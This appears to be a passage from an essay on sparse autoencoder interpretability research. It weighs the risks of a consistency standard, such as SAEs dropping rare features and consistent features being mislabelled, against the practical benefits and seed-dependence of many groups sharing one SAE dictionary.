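A standard could also do harm. Song and colleagues themselves warn that features for low-resource languages, minority groups or rare behaviours may recur less often, and that researchers may then overlook them. A developer could even raise the average score by training SAEs that drop rare features. Song and colleagues suggest reporting scores with feature frequency, which would make such losses easier to see. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation* argues for publishing reconstruction results together with decoder agreement relative to chance, agreement between activations on new data,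 and a check against known features or a practical task.

Song et al. and Lamsiyah et al. both point out that high consistency doesn't make a feature's label correct. Even if every run learned the same feature, researchers could all misdescribe it in the same way.

Having everyone work with one dictionary also has practical advantages. Groups that share an SAE don't have to match features between dictionaries, and they can reuse labels from earlier projects. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a reusable set of features can support exploratory work. Chanin's noise measurements were possible because the SAE stayed fixed.

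Song and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same practice, since any accident of a dictionary's seed affects more projects when more of them share it. Researchers writing a hundred papers on one SAE can correct each other's analyses, but all their results still depend on a single seed. The publisher can best fix this, because extra seeds trained alongside the original share its activations, while each user who wanted them later would have to generate the activations again.
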